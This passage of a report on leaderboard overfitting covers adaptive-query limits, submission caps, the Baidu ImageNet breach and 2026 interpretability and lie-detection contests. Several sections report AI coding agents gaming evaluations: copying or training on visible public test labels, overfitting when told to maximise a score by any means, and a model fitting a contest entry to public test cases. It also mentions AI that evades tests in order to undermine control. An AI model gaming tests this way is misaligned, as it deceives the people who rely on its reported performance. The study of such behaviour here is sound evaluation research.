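A simpler attack, which submits every one-feature model once and combines the best, had little success against the Ladder because few entries received a new score. The step-forward version needs only one useful piece of information per round. In a simulation with 1,000 meaningless features and 120 people, ten rounds lowered the displayed error to about 0.4, on a scale where predicting the average for everyone scores 1, though the model's error on new people should have been close to 1.

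The team then used data from an Alzheimer's disease contest in which entrants predicted people's scores on a test of mental ability from brain scans. The data covered 628 people, divided about equally between training, the running leaderboard and the final set. The team shuffled the scores within each part so that there was nothing to learn. The Ladder still overfitted, and more with each round. With a step similar to that of Blum and Hardt's automatic version, 794 submissions were typically enough to make the displayed error more than 0.05 too low. With a much stricter step, even 1,785 submissions weren't enough.

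This attack is closer to MIB than the majority vote is, because it builds a model one part at a time without setting individual answers. An entrant could try to choose a circuit's connections in the same way, but 794 submissions would take more than seven years at two a week.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose a fix called LadderBoot, which shows an average score from a few random resamples of the hidden data. With ten resamples, the noise made it hard to see which feature had caused a jump. With 1,000, the average was so precise that the attack worked again. An entrant could also remove the noise by submitting the same model many times and averaging the scores, so the organiser would still have to limit submissions or reject duplicates.

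### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, by Cynthia Dwork and co-authors, presents another approach, an algorithm called Thresholdout. It compares each entry's score on the public training data with its score on the hidden data, adding noise to the comparison. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, which the entrant could have calculated without help. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it returns the hidden score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

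For example, a detector that scores 95 percent on the training data and 94 percent on the hidden data would get the reply "95". One that scores 95 and 82 would get a reply near 82 and use up part of the budget. An entrant could therefore test a great many detectors, but would soon exhaust the budget by repeatedly overfitting.

The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a mathematical condition that replacing any single hidden item hardly changes the probability of any reply. Entrants can't fit their work to particular items if no reply depends much on those items. The strength of the guarantee depends on the budget, the amount of noise and the number of hidden items.

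MIB already has the two datasets that such a system would need: a private test set and a public one on which entrants can calculate their own scores. With a threshold of 0.10 and little noise, 73 of the 86 baseline CPR results would have used none of the budget. The organisers would have had to reveal private scores only for the other 13, including the suspicious ones on the harder AI2 questions.

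### Limits on adaptive querying

No leaderboard can answer an unlimited number of adaptive questions accurately. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) summarise the known limits in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* With n hidden items, practical algorithms that use randomness can answer about n² questions, and no practical algorithm can answer many more. They also report that an attacker with unlimited computing power can make any algorithm without randomness fail after only about n questions. For 1,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first limit is about a million questions and the second is about a thousand.

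The Ladder isn't random, yet its guarantee covers far more than n entries. This is possible because the limits apply to methods that must estimate the quality of every entry, while the Ladder has the easier task of tracking only the best.

When a contest has few submissions, the minimum number of hidden items depends mostly on ordinary sampling error. According to *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026), answering k adaptive questions to within an error of α takes at least about √k/α + 1/α² items, if the pool of possible items is large enough. For an error of five percentage points (α = 0.05), the second term is 400, and the first term is smaller until k reaches 400. It is not yet known whether any method can work with this few items.

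Another approach is to count rounds of feedback instead of entries. If an entrant submits 20 circuits in two batches of ten, the second batch can depend on scores from the first, but circuits within a batch can't depend on each other's scores. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) explains that an analyst who knows the number of rounds can calculate a limit on the error in advance. An organiser could limit the rounds by releasing scores once a month instead of immediately. But batches don't help much if the scores are exact, since the majority vote needs only two rounds. The guarantee for several rounds requires carefully chosen noise.

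### Leaderboards with many scores

Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may explain why researchers often overfit less than the theory allows. Researchers who respond only to clear improvements on the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Allouah and Duchi argue that this protection weakens when a leaderboard reports several scores for each entry, as MIB does for its pairings of models and tasks.

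New records soon become rare when a benchmark has a single score, but with several scores many more entries can count as records, because users may weight the scores differently and an entry that looks poor under one weighting may be the best under another. Each record gives the entrant new information. Allouah and Duchi prove that, if users may choose any weighting, the number of hidden items needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of scores, up to the order of √k, the number needed to estimate the quality of all k entries. This requirement remains even if the benchmark announces only which entry is best, without any scores.

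They tested the idea on past results from four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten scores. One attacker saw the overall score of each entry that set a new record. Another saw the separate scores of each entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on every score. Each attacker combined its successful programs by majority vote. The table shows how often the final program came first on the items used for feedback but not on held-out items.

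| Benchmark | Attacker who saw overall records | Attacker who saw separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

The attackers made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, far more than any contest with a weekly limit would accept. The experiment shows that extra scores help a determined attacker, but it provides little evidence about what someone could do with 22 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary research. Their remedy, the Frontier Ladder, publishes an entry's scores, with noise added, only if the entry clearly beats the earlier ones under at least one weighting.

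*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) offers a different explanation for why ordinary research overfits so little. There are far fewer short descriptions than long ones, so a strategy that fits into a short description can encode little about the accidents of the test set. This is similar to the counting argument behind the Ladder. In one of the paper's experiments with research agents based on Claude, a fresh agent reproduced a language-modelling strategy from a 16-token summary with no loss on held-out data.

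The explanation depends on the agents' goal. When the researchers gave the agents access to validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, the agents did overfit. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result.

### Use on live leaderboards

It is unclear whether any live leaderboard, in interpretability or elsewhere, uses the Ladder, its successors or the reusable holdout. In 2015, Blum and Hardt left a trial in a real competition for the future. A year later, Chaibub Neto and colleagues planned to use their versions in the DREAM challenges, a series of biomedical contests that often allowed only three submissions. They thought a conservative limit of 300 submissions might be safe with LadderBoot on the Alzheimer's data.

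Organisers have practical reasons to prefer simpler protections, such as MIB's weekly limit or the separate final set in Aletheia's Quest. Small test sets need large steps or a lot of noise, and either can hide real progress. Chaibub Neto and colleagues warn that entrants may give up if the displayed score rarely changes. An interpretability researcher who submits a new circuit usually wants to know its score even if it came second, and the Ladder would withhold that score.

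## Submission limits and the evidence on overfitting

A submission limit caps how much an entrant can learn about the hidden items from scores. With 1,000 yes/no items, each score is one of 1,001 possible numbers, so k scores can distinguish at most 1,001^k sets of answers. There are 2^1000 possible sets, so an entrant needs at least 101 scores to be certain of every answer. At two submissions a week, that takes about a year.

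Far fewer scores are enough to inflate a result. The table shows the results of the majority-vote attack from the previous section on 1,000 hidden items, where random guessing scores 50 percent.

| Rule | Scores, one account | Final result | Scores, 30 accounts | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two a week for 11 weeks, as in the MIB contest | 22 | 55% | 660 | 74% |
| Two a week for a year | 104 | 60% | 3,120 | 92% |
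| Five a day for a year, Kaggle's common rate | 1,825 | 86% | 54,750 | Nearly 100% |

These are worst cases for contests that collect answers, and an ordinary circuit can't carry out the attack. But they show how much a limit depends on counting entrants correctly. Thirty accounts making two submissions a week each get more scores than one account making five a day.

Organisers can also reduce what each score reveals. Rounding to whole percentage points leaves 101 possible values and modestly raises the minimum number of scores, from 101 to 151. Withholding small improvements can do more. In one attack that Allouah and Duchi simulated on the benchmark HELM Capabilities, the attacker's program falsely came first in 56 percent of trials. Showing only records that beat the previous best by more than half a point cut that share to 8.4 percent. The same rule helped much less when the leaderboard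 also gave separate scores for each task, and the share was still 66.8 percent.

Releasing results monthly wouldn't change the number of scores, but it would cut the rounds of feedback from as many as 104 a year to 12.

The number of submissions can also understate how much information an organiser reveals. A complete entry in MIB's circuit track gets a CPR and a CMD score for each of 11 model-task pairs, so two submissions a week can return 44 scores.

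### Baidu's ImageNet accounts

The best-known breach of a submission limit involved ImageNet, an image collection whose organisers ran an annual recognition challenge and a server that scored entries on hidden test labels. The server allowed two submissions a week. On May 19, 2015, the organisers announced that an unnamed group had got around this limit by creating several accounts (ImageNet, 2015).

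ImageNet (2015) published a fuller statement on June 2, identifying a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu that had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014, and May 13, 2015. A single account was allowed about 48 in that time. The team made more than 40 of its submissions in five days in March.

The organisers said that a team could use this to test many nearly identical systems and report whichever scored best by chance, for a "small but potentially significant" gain. It could also use the test data to decide which methods to develop further. The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other people's, and asked it not to submit to the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. The request covered every task in the challenge because the tasks shared some data. The team apologised for what it called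 a mistake and added a note to its paper.

The statement gives no estimate of how much the extra submissions raised the team's score, but its figures show why the breach was hard to spot. The 30 accounts made 200 submissions over more than five months, or about seven each, well below the limit for a single account. Even the 40 submissions in March could have fitted within the accounts' separate weekly allowances. The organisers noticed the pattern on May 14, the day after the period ended.

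The rule assumed that one account was one entrant, as the basic Ladder does. Blum and Hardt also describe a version that avoids this assumption by using one copy of the Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team. To rank a new entry, the organiser compares it with the entry in first place, then second, and so on, stopping once the rank is known. Opening more accounts doesn't create more copies of the Ladder, so it doesn't give an entrant extra scores.

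Even a perfect identity check would limit only what each person learns. If 50 honest teams each submit twice a week and publish what worked, the field gets 100 scores a week from the same hidden items.

### Coding agents and the number of attempts

The time people needed to build entries also limited how many they could submit, and coding agents have removed much of that work. Clark's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* describes tests in which the contest host DrivenData gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 24 hours to work on past contests. In a contest on scoring recordings of children's reading exercises, Codex produced 62 different submissions with hours to spare. Submitting them all at two a week would take 31 weeks. The tests used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex, which are now several versions old, so a current agent could probably produce more.

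According to NVIDIA, the winner of Kaggle's March 2026 Playground contest, to predict which customers would leave a telecoms company, guided agents based on three companies' language models and combined 150 predictive models chosen from 850. An entrant can do most of that selection on their own data, without using the leaderboard. But a person with 850 candidates has more reason to want extra leaderboard scores than a person with five, and an agent could easily spread submissions over many accounts.

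Agents do overfit when they repeatedly improve a score based on little data. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports an experiment in which a coding agent had to pick 32 of 107 computer-use tasks and predict a model's score on all 107 from its results on those 32. The agent had results from six models, and after each attempt it learned only its average prediction error when each of the six was left out in turn. Over 34 attempts, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never had, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. MIB's submission limit would let an entrant make 34 attempts in 17 weeks, although six models is a much smaller sample than any of MIB's test sets.

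*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examines systems that repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the versions that score best. The study rescored 30 runs on private tests from the programming-contest site AtCoder and found that the choice of problem predicted overfitting better than the choice of system. On one problem, three of the four systems had improved their public score while their private score got worse.

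The same difficulty appears when agents choose which of their own entries to submit. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests agents on old Kaggle contests and awards medals by the final ranking, because Kaggle entries sometimes overfit to the running leaderboard. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that difference comes from agents overfitting their validation data, and some from errors in measuring their own performance. Picking the highest test score also benefits from luck on the test items, so the figure overstates what better judgement alone could gain.

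Some agents cheat outright if they can see the answers. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) adapted 34 Kaggle tasks so that the labels for the public test were in the agent's working folder, then repeatedly asked 13 agents for a higher public score. Agents exploited the labels in 403 of 1,326 runs, and more capable agents did so more often. When the user applied more pressure, the first exploit came at round 4 on average instead of round 20. In a follow-up test, explicitly telling agents not to exploit the labels cut the rate of exploitation from 100 to 8.3 percent.

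Most of this exploitation would be impossible on a hidden test set. Agents copied the labels in 53 percent of the exploitative rounds and trained on them in 47 percent, and some rounds involved both. They tuned their settings on the public test in about 10 percent. Tuning is the only one of these methods that still works when an entrant can't see the labels, and a submission limit restrains it.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

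The theory of adaptive querying suggests that thousands of submissions could make a test set unreliable through overfitting. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for this effect in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Overfitting should make scores on the running leaderboard higher than the final scores.

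The contests showed very little overfitting. In the 34 scored by plain accuracy, the average difference between running leaderboard and final scores was mostly within two percentage points, and about as likely to be positive as negative. One of these contests had 35,247 submissions. Another, on speech recognition, had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 items behind its running leaderboard, yet its best entries tended to do slightly better on the final items.

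A stricter test did find signs of mild overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how large the differences should be if each test set had been split at random. In most of the four largest accuracy contests, large differences were more common than a random split would produce. They were most common among the top tenth of entries and least common among teams' first submissions, as one would expect from overfitting. But the effects were small, typically under one percentage point.

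Five contests had much larger differences. One didn't split its data at random, and another took its roughly 4,000 items from the brain recordings of just seven people. The other three had between 90 and 209 items in their running or final set. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as special cases rather than examples of adaptive overfitting, partly because the difference shrank among the very best entries. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum, and question whether restricting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable.

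The study can't settle how much entrants would overfit without a submission limit, because Kaggle limited submissions in its contests. Entrants also knew that a separate final set would decide the prizes, which gave them a reason not to tune their entries to the running leaderboard. The results show that honest entrants overfit little under these conditions.

Averages can hide individual teams that overfit badly. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest in which nearly 2,000 participants tried to detect Higgs bosons. The team leading the running leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it fell to eighth in the final ranking. The organisers plotted its performance and found a sharp peak on the public items that was missing on the private ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of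 contests, finds that public and private scores usually rise and fall together but can vary considerably.

### Rebuilt image tests

Better evidence about unlimited reuse comes from two benchmarks with public labels. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, studied the CIFAR-10 test set and ImageNet's validation set, which most researchers used as a test set. Anyone could score models locally on either set as often as they liked, and people had been doing so for almost a decade.

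The team made new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as it could, using the same image sources, similar search terms and the same labelling instructions. The new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000 images and the new ImageNet set had 10,000. Old models were less accurate on the new sets than on the originals, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

A drop like this can have three causes:

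- Researchers have tuned the models to the old images.
- The new images are harder on average.
- The new sample happens to be unlucky.

With 10,000 images, bad luck accounts for about one percentage point at most. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Newer models had come out of more years of tuning on the old images. If tuning explained the drop, they should have lost the most, but they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the relationship was roughly

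new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

A model that scores 90 percent on the old images would score about 79 percent on the new ones, and a model that scores 95 percent would score about 88. A five-point improvement on the old test therefore becomes 8.5 points on the new one. On ImageNet, each point of improvement on the old test became about 1.1 points on the new one. The models' ranking hardly changed on either benchmark.

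Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images they had collected, they almost exactly reproduced the original ImageNet scores. This is strong evidence that years of unlimited scoring did little harm to these two rankings, though both test sets were large. The original CIFAR-10 test set had 10,000 images, and ImageNet's validation set had 50,000.

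### Similar models reveal less

One explanation for these results is that researchers keep testing models that make the same mistakes. Suppose two detectors each classify 75 percent of statements correctly. If their errors were independent, they would be right or wrong together on about 63 percent of the statements. If they are right or wrong together on 95 percent, chance affects both scores in much the same way, and researchers learn little more about the test set from the second score.

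*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how often 66 ImageNet models were right or wrong on the same images. On average, two models were right or wrong together on 85 percent of images, compared with the 62 percent expected if their errors were independent. All 66 models got the same 27.8 percent of images right and the same 4.7 percent wrong.

They then calculated how many models could be scored on the same test set before one of the scores was likely to be off by more than a percentage point. The standard calculation for models chosen without feedback gives about 257,000. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that number roughly fourfold. For models found by an automatic search on CIFAR-10, which agreed on more than 97 percent of images, the number rose by a factor of 10 to 12.

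Adaptive querying uses up this allowance much faster, because the calculation has to cover every model an entrant might have built in response to different scores. Mania and colleagues show that similarity can help here too, but how much it helps depends on how similar all those possible models are. They regard similarity as one part of the explanation, alongside others such as Blum and Hardt's idea that researchers respond only to clear improvements.

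Similarity between entries may also protect MIB from overfitting. Most circuits in the 2025 contest came from variations on edge attribution patching, so they may well have succeeded and failed on the same sentences. The organisers could check by comparing the entries' results sentence by sentence. But similarity doesn't reduce the sampling error from a small test set. With 1,000 items, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 75 percent of the time has a standard error of 1.4 points, so even a single score can easily be off by more than one point.

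### Small tests and language models

More recent work on language models gives mixed evidence on overfitting. On the rebuilt SQuAD test sets, scores barely dropped on new Wikipedia questions, which suggests little overfitting. Fregonara and colleagues also found that the ranking hardly changes if everyone tunes on the test set, but their results depend heavily on the amount of data and on who does the tuning.

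Their experiment covered eight types of model on each of five datasets. The table shows the average gain from choosing settings by test score, and how many of the eight types overtook a rival when they were tuned on the test set and the rival was tuned on validation data.

| Dataset | Items in total | Average gain, in points | Types that overtook a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2,767 | 1.8 | 5 |
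| MNIST-1D (simplified handwritten digits) | 4,000 | 1.1 | 3 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 4,076 | 1.3 | 5 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 9,594 | 0.6 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 60,000 | 0.1 | 1 |

The gain is largest on the smallest dataset and smallest on the largest one. Sampling error would produce a similar pattern, but the datasets also differ in difficulty, so size may not explain all of it.

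Of the 40 types, 18 overtook a rival when only one side tuned on the test set, but only 2 did when both sides tuned on it. Uneven access to the test set therefore distorts a ranking more than equal access does, even if equal access inflates everyone's scores. A limit that honest teams obey and one team evades, as in the ImageNet case, could distort the ranking more than having no limit.

The studies of Kaggle and ImageNet also mostly covered benchmarks with one main score. Allouah and Duchi caution that those studies' reassuring results may not carry over to language-model benchmarks that report many scores.

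Much of the concern about language-model benchmarks is about models training on the test data, not about repeated scoring. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) compares leading models on HELM Lite with versions of T5, a much smaller model, trained on the public test sets. One T5 version beat the best leading model on nine of the ten tasks, including the general-knowledge test MMLU, where it scored 93.8 percent against 80.9, but it scored zero on the tenth. Preventing this would have required hiding the test set, because a submission limit does not keep the answers out of the training data.

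### Whether interpretability benchmarks need a limit

The case against limits is that honest entrants overfit very little, even after thousands of attempts. A limit therefore slows down many honest entrants to guard against a few dishonest ones, who can get around it by opening more accounts. Larger test sets would protect the scores without slowing anyone down.

This argument is convincing for a benchmark with 10,000 hidden items, but MIB's private sets have between 50 and 1,188. Roelofs and colleagues set aside contests with tiny test sets as special cases, and their survey excluded any contest with fewer than 1,000 submissions. The 2025 MIB contest had only ten methods, so one overfitted method can change which comes first. Some leads were only a few hundredths of a point of CPR.

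For the smallest test sets, though, a submission limit isn't enough. If 22 methods all had a true accuracy of 90 percent, the best score on 50 items would typically be about 8 points too high, compared with 1.8 points on 1,000 items. Even with only two entries, the better score on 50 items would typically be about 2.4 points too high. A program generates MIB's multiple-choice questions, so adding more should take much less work than collecting new medical records or labelled photographs. The AI2 set is harder to extend because people wrote its questions.

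The strongest argument for MIB's submission limit is that it restricts honest entrants relatively little, since they can still use the public test set without limit. That unlimited access also makes the limit less effective on tasks where the public items closely resemble the private ones.

### What limits cost entrants

Honest entrants use submissions to find mistakes and to improve their rank. In the Kaggle contest that Blum and Hardt studied, 45 of the 1,830 submissions, or 2.5 percent, failed processing. If such failures count towards a limit of two a week, each one wastes half a week's allowance. MIB avoids this by not counting entries that fail its format check. But a file can pass the check and still contain an error, such as importance scores with the wrong sign, and the entrant may learn of it only from a bad score. A team that needs four attempts to find the error uses two weeks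 of an 11-week contest.

An organiser could reduce this problem by letting entrants run the complete scoring program on public items as often as they like, much like CodaLab's trial run for SQuAD. Errors that occur only on hidden items would still be hard to fix.

Submission limits have a mixed effect on groups with little computing power. A limit stops a rich laboratory from submitting hundreds of variants, but the laboratory can still build them, test them all on its own machines and submit the two best each week. A small group without the hardware to do this depends more on the organiser's server, so the limit takes away a larger share of its feedback. In DrivenData's tests, letting Codex work for nine days instead of one raised its best rank in the reading contest from 12th to 7th out of 37. Clark reports that training took up most of the agents' time and that hardware remained a significant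 constraint.

MIB's public test set is also less useful to a group that can't run an eight-billion-parameter model many times. The BlackboxNLP contest helped such groups by accepting entries that covered only two models, so a team could use GPT-2 and Qwen and leave out Llama. Extra submissions would help them further, but the organiser would have to decide who qualified and check that a larger group wasn't using their accounts.

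## Final scoring on data no entrant has queried

An organiser can let entrants query one hidden set freely instead of rationing scores, and then rank them on another, as Kaggle does with the two parts of its test data. Overfitting to the running leaderboard then doesn't help entrants in the final ranking.

The final set can contain more items of the kind entrants practised on, or items of a new kind. The 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge ranks entries on newly generated networks of the same kind as the practice networks. Aletheia's Quest, also from 2026, ranks lie detectors on hidden datasets that may contain unfamiliar kinds of lies.

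### Predicting a random network's average activations

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, runs the White-Box Estimation Challenge with the contest platform AIcrowd. Entrants write a program that reads the weights of a small neural network and predicts the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. The networks are untrained, and their weights and inputs are random.

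In Phase 1 of the contest, each network took a list of 256 random numbers, x, and passed it through 32 layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of weights, W, and replaces negative results with zero:

h₀ = x

hₗ = max(0, Wₗ × hₗ₋₁)

The entrant has to predict the average of h₃₂ over all random inputs. It has no exact formula, but anyone can estimate it by running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. The difficulty is the compute budget, which AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) sets at 272 billion arithmetic operations per network, enough for about 65,000 plain runs. The organisers use about 15,000 times as much compute, or roughly a billion runs, to calculate the reference answer.

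Entrants can improve on plain sampling by choosing the inputs cleverly, or they can avoid sampling and use the weights to calculate how the spread of activations changes from layer to layer. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center says it prefers the second approach because running a highly intelligent AI system on many inputs may reveal nothing. Such a system might undermine human control only in unusual situations and recognise the tests meant to catch it. The organisation hopes to develop methods on random networks and later adapt them to trained ones.

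The score combines accuracy and cost, and lower is better. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* defines it for each network as

score = mean squared error × max(0.5, share of the budget used)

An entry with an error of 2 × 10⁻⁷ scores 2 × 10⁻⁷ if it uses the whole budget, and 1 × 10⁻⁷ if it uses half or less. This discount can outweigh a gain in accuracy. When one participant raised the number of samples from about 20,000 to 40,000, the error fell by 42 percent but the score got 15 percent worse.

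### New networks for the final ranking

To make another test case for this contest, the organisers only have to draw new random weights and run the reference calculation. AIcrowd published 1,000 practice networks for Phase 1, and teams could generate as many more as they wanted, so the only secret is which networks the organisers will use.

Phase 1 ran from June 18 to August 10, 2026, and each team could submit up to 50 times a day, or 2,700 times in all. The organisers ran every submission on the same 50 public and 50 private networks. Only the public networks counted towards the running leaderboard, and the organisers used the private ones to check whether an entry did suspiciously well on the public set.

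In *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (2026), a forum thread, a participant pointed out a suspicious submission before the organisers had mentioned any. It used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. A program that recognised the public networks and treated them differently could produce this pattern. The organisers didn't say whether this submission had done so. They replied that such entries would show a gap between their public and private results, and that neither result would decide the prizes.

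For the final ranking, the organisers rerun each team's chosen entries on networks generated from new private seeds. The new networks have the same dimensions and budget as the old ones, but no entry has run on them. This also removes any advantage from leaked information about the 50 private networks. For example, the participant in the forum thread could evidently see how much computation another team's entry had used on those networks.

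Teams could choose up to two entries, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 submission selection & Phase 2 Launch date* (2026) advised them to pick the ones they expected to generalise. If a team chose none, the organisers would take its two best entries from the running leaderboard. One participant objected that the official rules allowed only one entry per team.

### How many networks separate two close entries

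The organisers left the number of final networks open. They planned to look at the eligible entries and then generate enough networks to tell close competitors apart.

Team Puffi's results show why 50 networks may be too few. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), which summarises participants' technical reports with help from a language model, reports that the team tested a correction to its method on 50 networks. The correction reduced the error by 17.6 percent on average, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 7.8 to 26.3 percent, and the correction helped on only 34 networks.

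The interval extends about 9 points either side of the average, and its width shrinks with the square root of the number of networks. Team Puffi's best score on the running leaderboard was about 6 percent better than the best score of another team using a similar method. If the difference between those two entries varies from network to network as much as the values averaged here, the organisers would need about 120 networks to tell them apart. For a 2 percent difference, they would need about 1,100.

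If an organiser settles a close finish by adding networks until one entry is clearly ahead, the winner is more likely to be decided by chance, because each check is another opportunity for a lucky lead. The organiser can avoid this by fixing the number of extra networks in advance or by using a statistical test designed for repeated looks at the data. AIcrowd's rules provide for extra networks in close finishes. If entries are still tied after these are scored, the organisers compare their accuracy across all the layers and their use of computation.

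### Signs of overfitting in Phase 1

AIcrowd doesn't appear to have published final results for either phase of the contest, although a participant's forum post gives November 15 as the date for announcing the winners. Without those results, outsiders can't compare running leaderboard ranks with final ranks. Several teams tested their own entries on fresh networks, and their reports offer some indirect evidence.

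One team saved computation by ignoring activations below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off slightly improved results on its development networks but worsened them on 24 new ones, so the team kept the lower value. Another team adapted its choice of inputs to each network's weights. This improved results by about 8 percent in development but worsened them on the organisers' server. A third participant reported that GPT-5.5, which was helping to write the entry, had fitted it to the public test cases. A second language model caught this in an audit.

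A team that tries many small variations of its method will find some that happen to suit its test cases, even when those cases are random networks with no odd words or unusual photographs to memorise. Teams could catch the problem here because they could easily generate new networks. One participant used 200 networks to choose between methods and kept 200 more untouched until the end as a private final test set.

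An entry can also fail on new networks. If a program exceeds the budget or crashes, the organisers replace its prediction for that network with zeros, which can outweigh the gains from many small improvements. One participant cut the number of input pairs from 65,536 to 56,000 because the full set, though more accurate in local tests, left too little spare computation for difficult networks.

### Hidden networks and the compute meter

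The compute budget depends on a program called flopscope, which counts an entry's arithmetic operations. In Phase 1, entrants could also calculate outside flopscope, and the organisers converted the time this took into a deduction from the budget. The Alignment Research Center warned before the contest that the meter was "definitely hackable" and told entrants that they were responsible for not exploiting it.

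Hidden networks can't protect a meter like this from undercounting. If an entry does twice as much sampling as the meter records, its error will be about half what it should be for the recorded amount, whether the networks are public, private or generated later by the organisers. Comparing public and private scores therefore won't reveal the problem, and neither will scoring on the final set.

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* told entrants that the allowance for unmetered time was meant for handling data, and that the organisers would change how much that time counted if final entries were built to exploit it. The organisers also filtered out entries automatically. Since a filter can reject honest work, they let teams nominate a failed entry for the final ranking and reviewed each nomination individually.

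When Phase 1 closed, the organisers recalculated the public leaderboard, and its top two entries disappeared. According to jamesrahenry, they had scored about 190 and 13 times better than the entry that then took first place, and no published technique could account for such accuracy. Nearly all other scores stayed the same. One of the two authors reappeared at rank 32 with an ordinary score. This looks like a problem with the meter, but the census describes the entries as "removed, not explained", and they may have had different faults.

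The new leader's error was about one-eighteenth that of plain sampling, but its author hadn't yet published the method. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) states that winners must release their code under an open-source licence or give up the prize, so others will be able to check how a winning entry uses computation.

### The Phase 2 rules

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) prohibited all calculation outside flopscope. Entries could still use up to 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping, such as deciding which operation to run next, but using that time for calculation became grounds for disqualification. The organisers checked every submission automatically, passed doubtful ones to an AI agent, and had a person review any that remained unresolved. They could remove an entry after it had appeared on the leaderboard.

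| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 256 neurons wide, 32 layers | 1,024 neurons wide, 16 layers |
| Budget per network | 272 billion operations | About 2.2 trillion operations |
| Calculation outside the meter | Allowed, at a price | Prohibited |
| Submissions per team per day | 50 | 10 |

The lower submission limit may have had more to do with limiting computation than with overfitting. Phase 2 allowed about eight times as much computation per network as Phase 1. If the number of networks per entry stayed the same, a team making 10 submissions a day in Phase 2 could use 1.6 times as much computation as a team making 50 a day in Phase 1. The new limit still allowed about 610 submissions over the 61 days of Phase 2, compared with 22 in the whole MIB contest.

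For the first week, up to 10 failed submissions a day didn't count towards the limit, so teams could adapt their entries to the new rules without using up their attempts.

Repeated corrections to the meter also disrupted teams' work, because an update can change how much compute is counted for an operation that a team has spent weeks optimising. In *Request to extend the deadline of Phase 1*, a participant complained that every flopscope update "effectively changes the rules of the competition" and asked when the organisers would freeze the setup. The organisers had promised to rescore earlier Phase 1 entries after any major change, which kept the leaderboard consistent but didn't make up for the time those teams had lost.

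In Phase 2, the organisers planned to correct some of the faults participants had reported, rescore the affected entries, and only then let teams choose their final ones. This order matters because a team choosing by the old scores might pick an entry that does badly under the new scoring. Organisers can wait until entries close to generate the final networks, but entrants need to know the scoring rule while they can still change their entries.

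### Lie detectors with and without access to internals

Cadenza Labs, a research group that works on lie detection, ran Aletheia's Quest in July 2026 with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that gives researchers access to the internals of large models. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted at least one entry.

In Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), each detector received transcripts of conversations with a suspect model and scored how likely each transcript was to contain a lie. A statement counts as a lie if the model believes it to be false. To find out what a model believes, the organisers question it repeatedly when it has no reason to lie. The suspect models came from three families and had between 27 and 120 billion parameters. Some had extra training that changed their style of lying, such as a version of Gemma that called Somalia "a delicious type of pasta".

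The contest had two tracks. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, ask the suspect further questions and consult a smaller trusted model called the judge. In the white-box track, it could also see the suspect's activations and output probabilities. Teams could submit every 30 minutes, or about 1,500 times in a month, and received scores on two hidden validation sets, Iris and Notus.

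From the fourth week, the organisers ranked entries by AUROC, which here is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. The table shows the AUROC of two baselines and EleutherAI's final entries, as listed in EleutherAI's retrospective.

| Detector | Iris: Nemotron | Iris: Qwen | Iris: Gemma | Notus: Nemotron | Notus: Qwen | Notus: Gemma |
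|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge (black-box) | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 |
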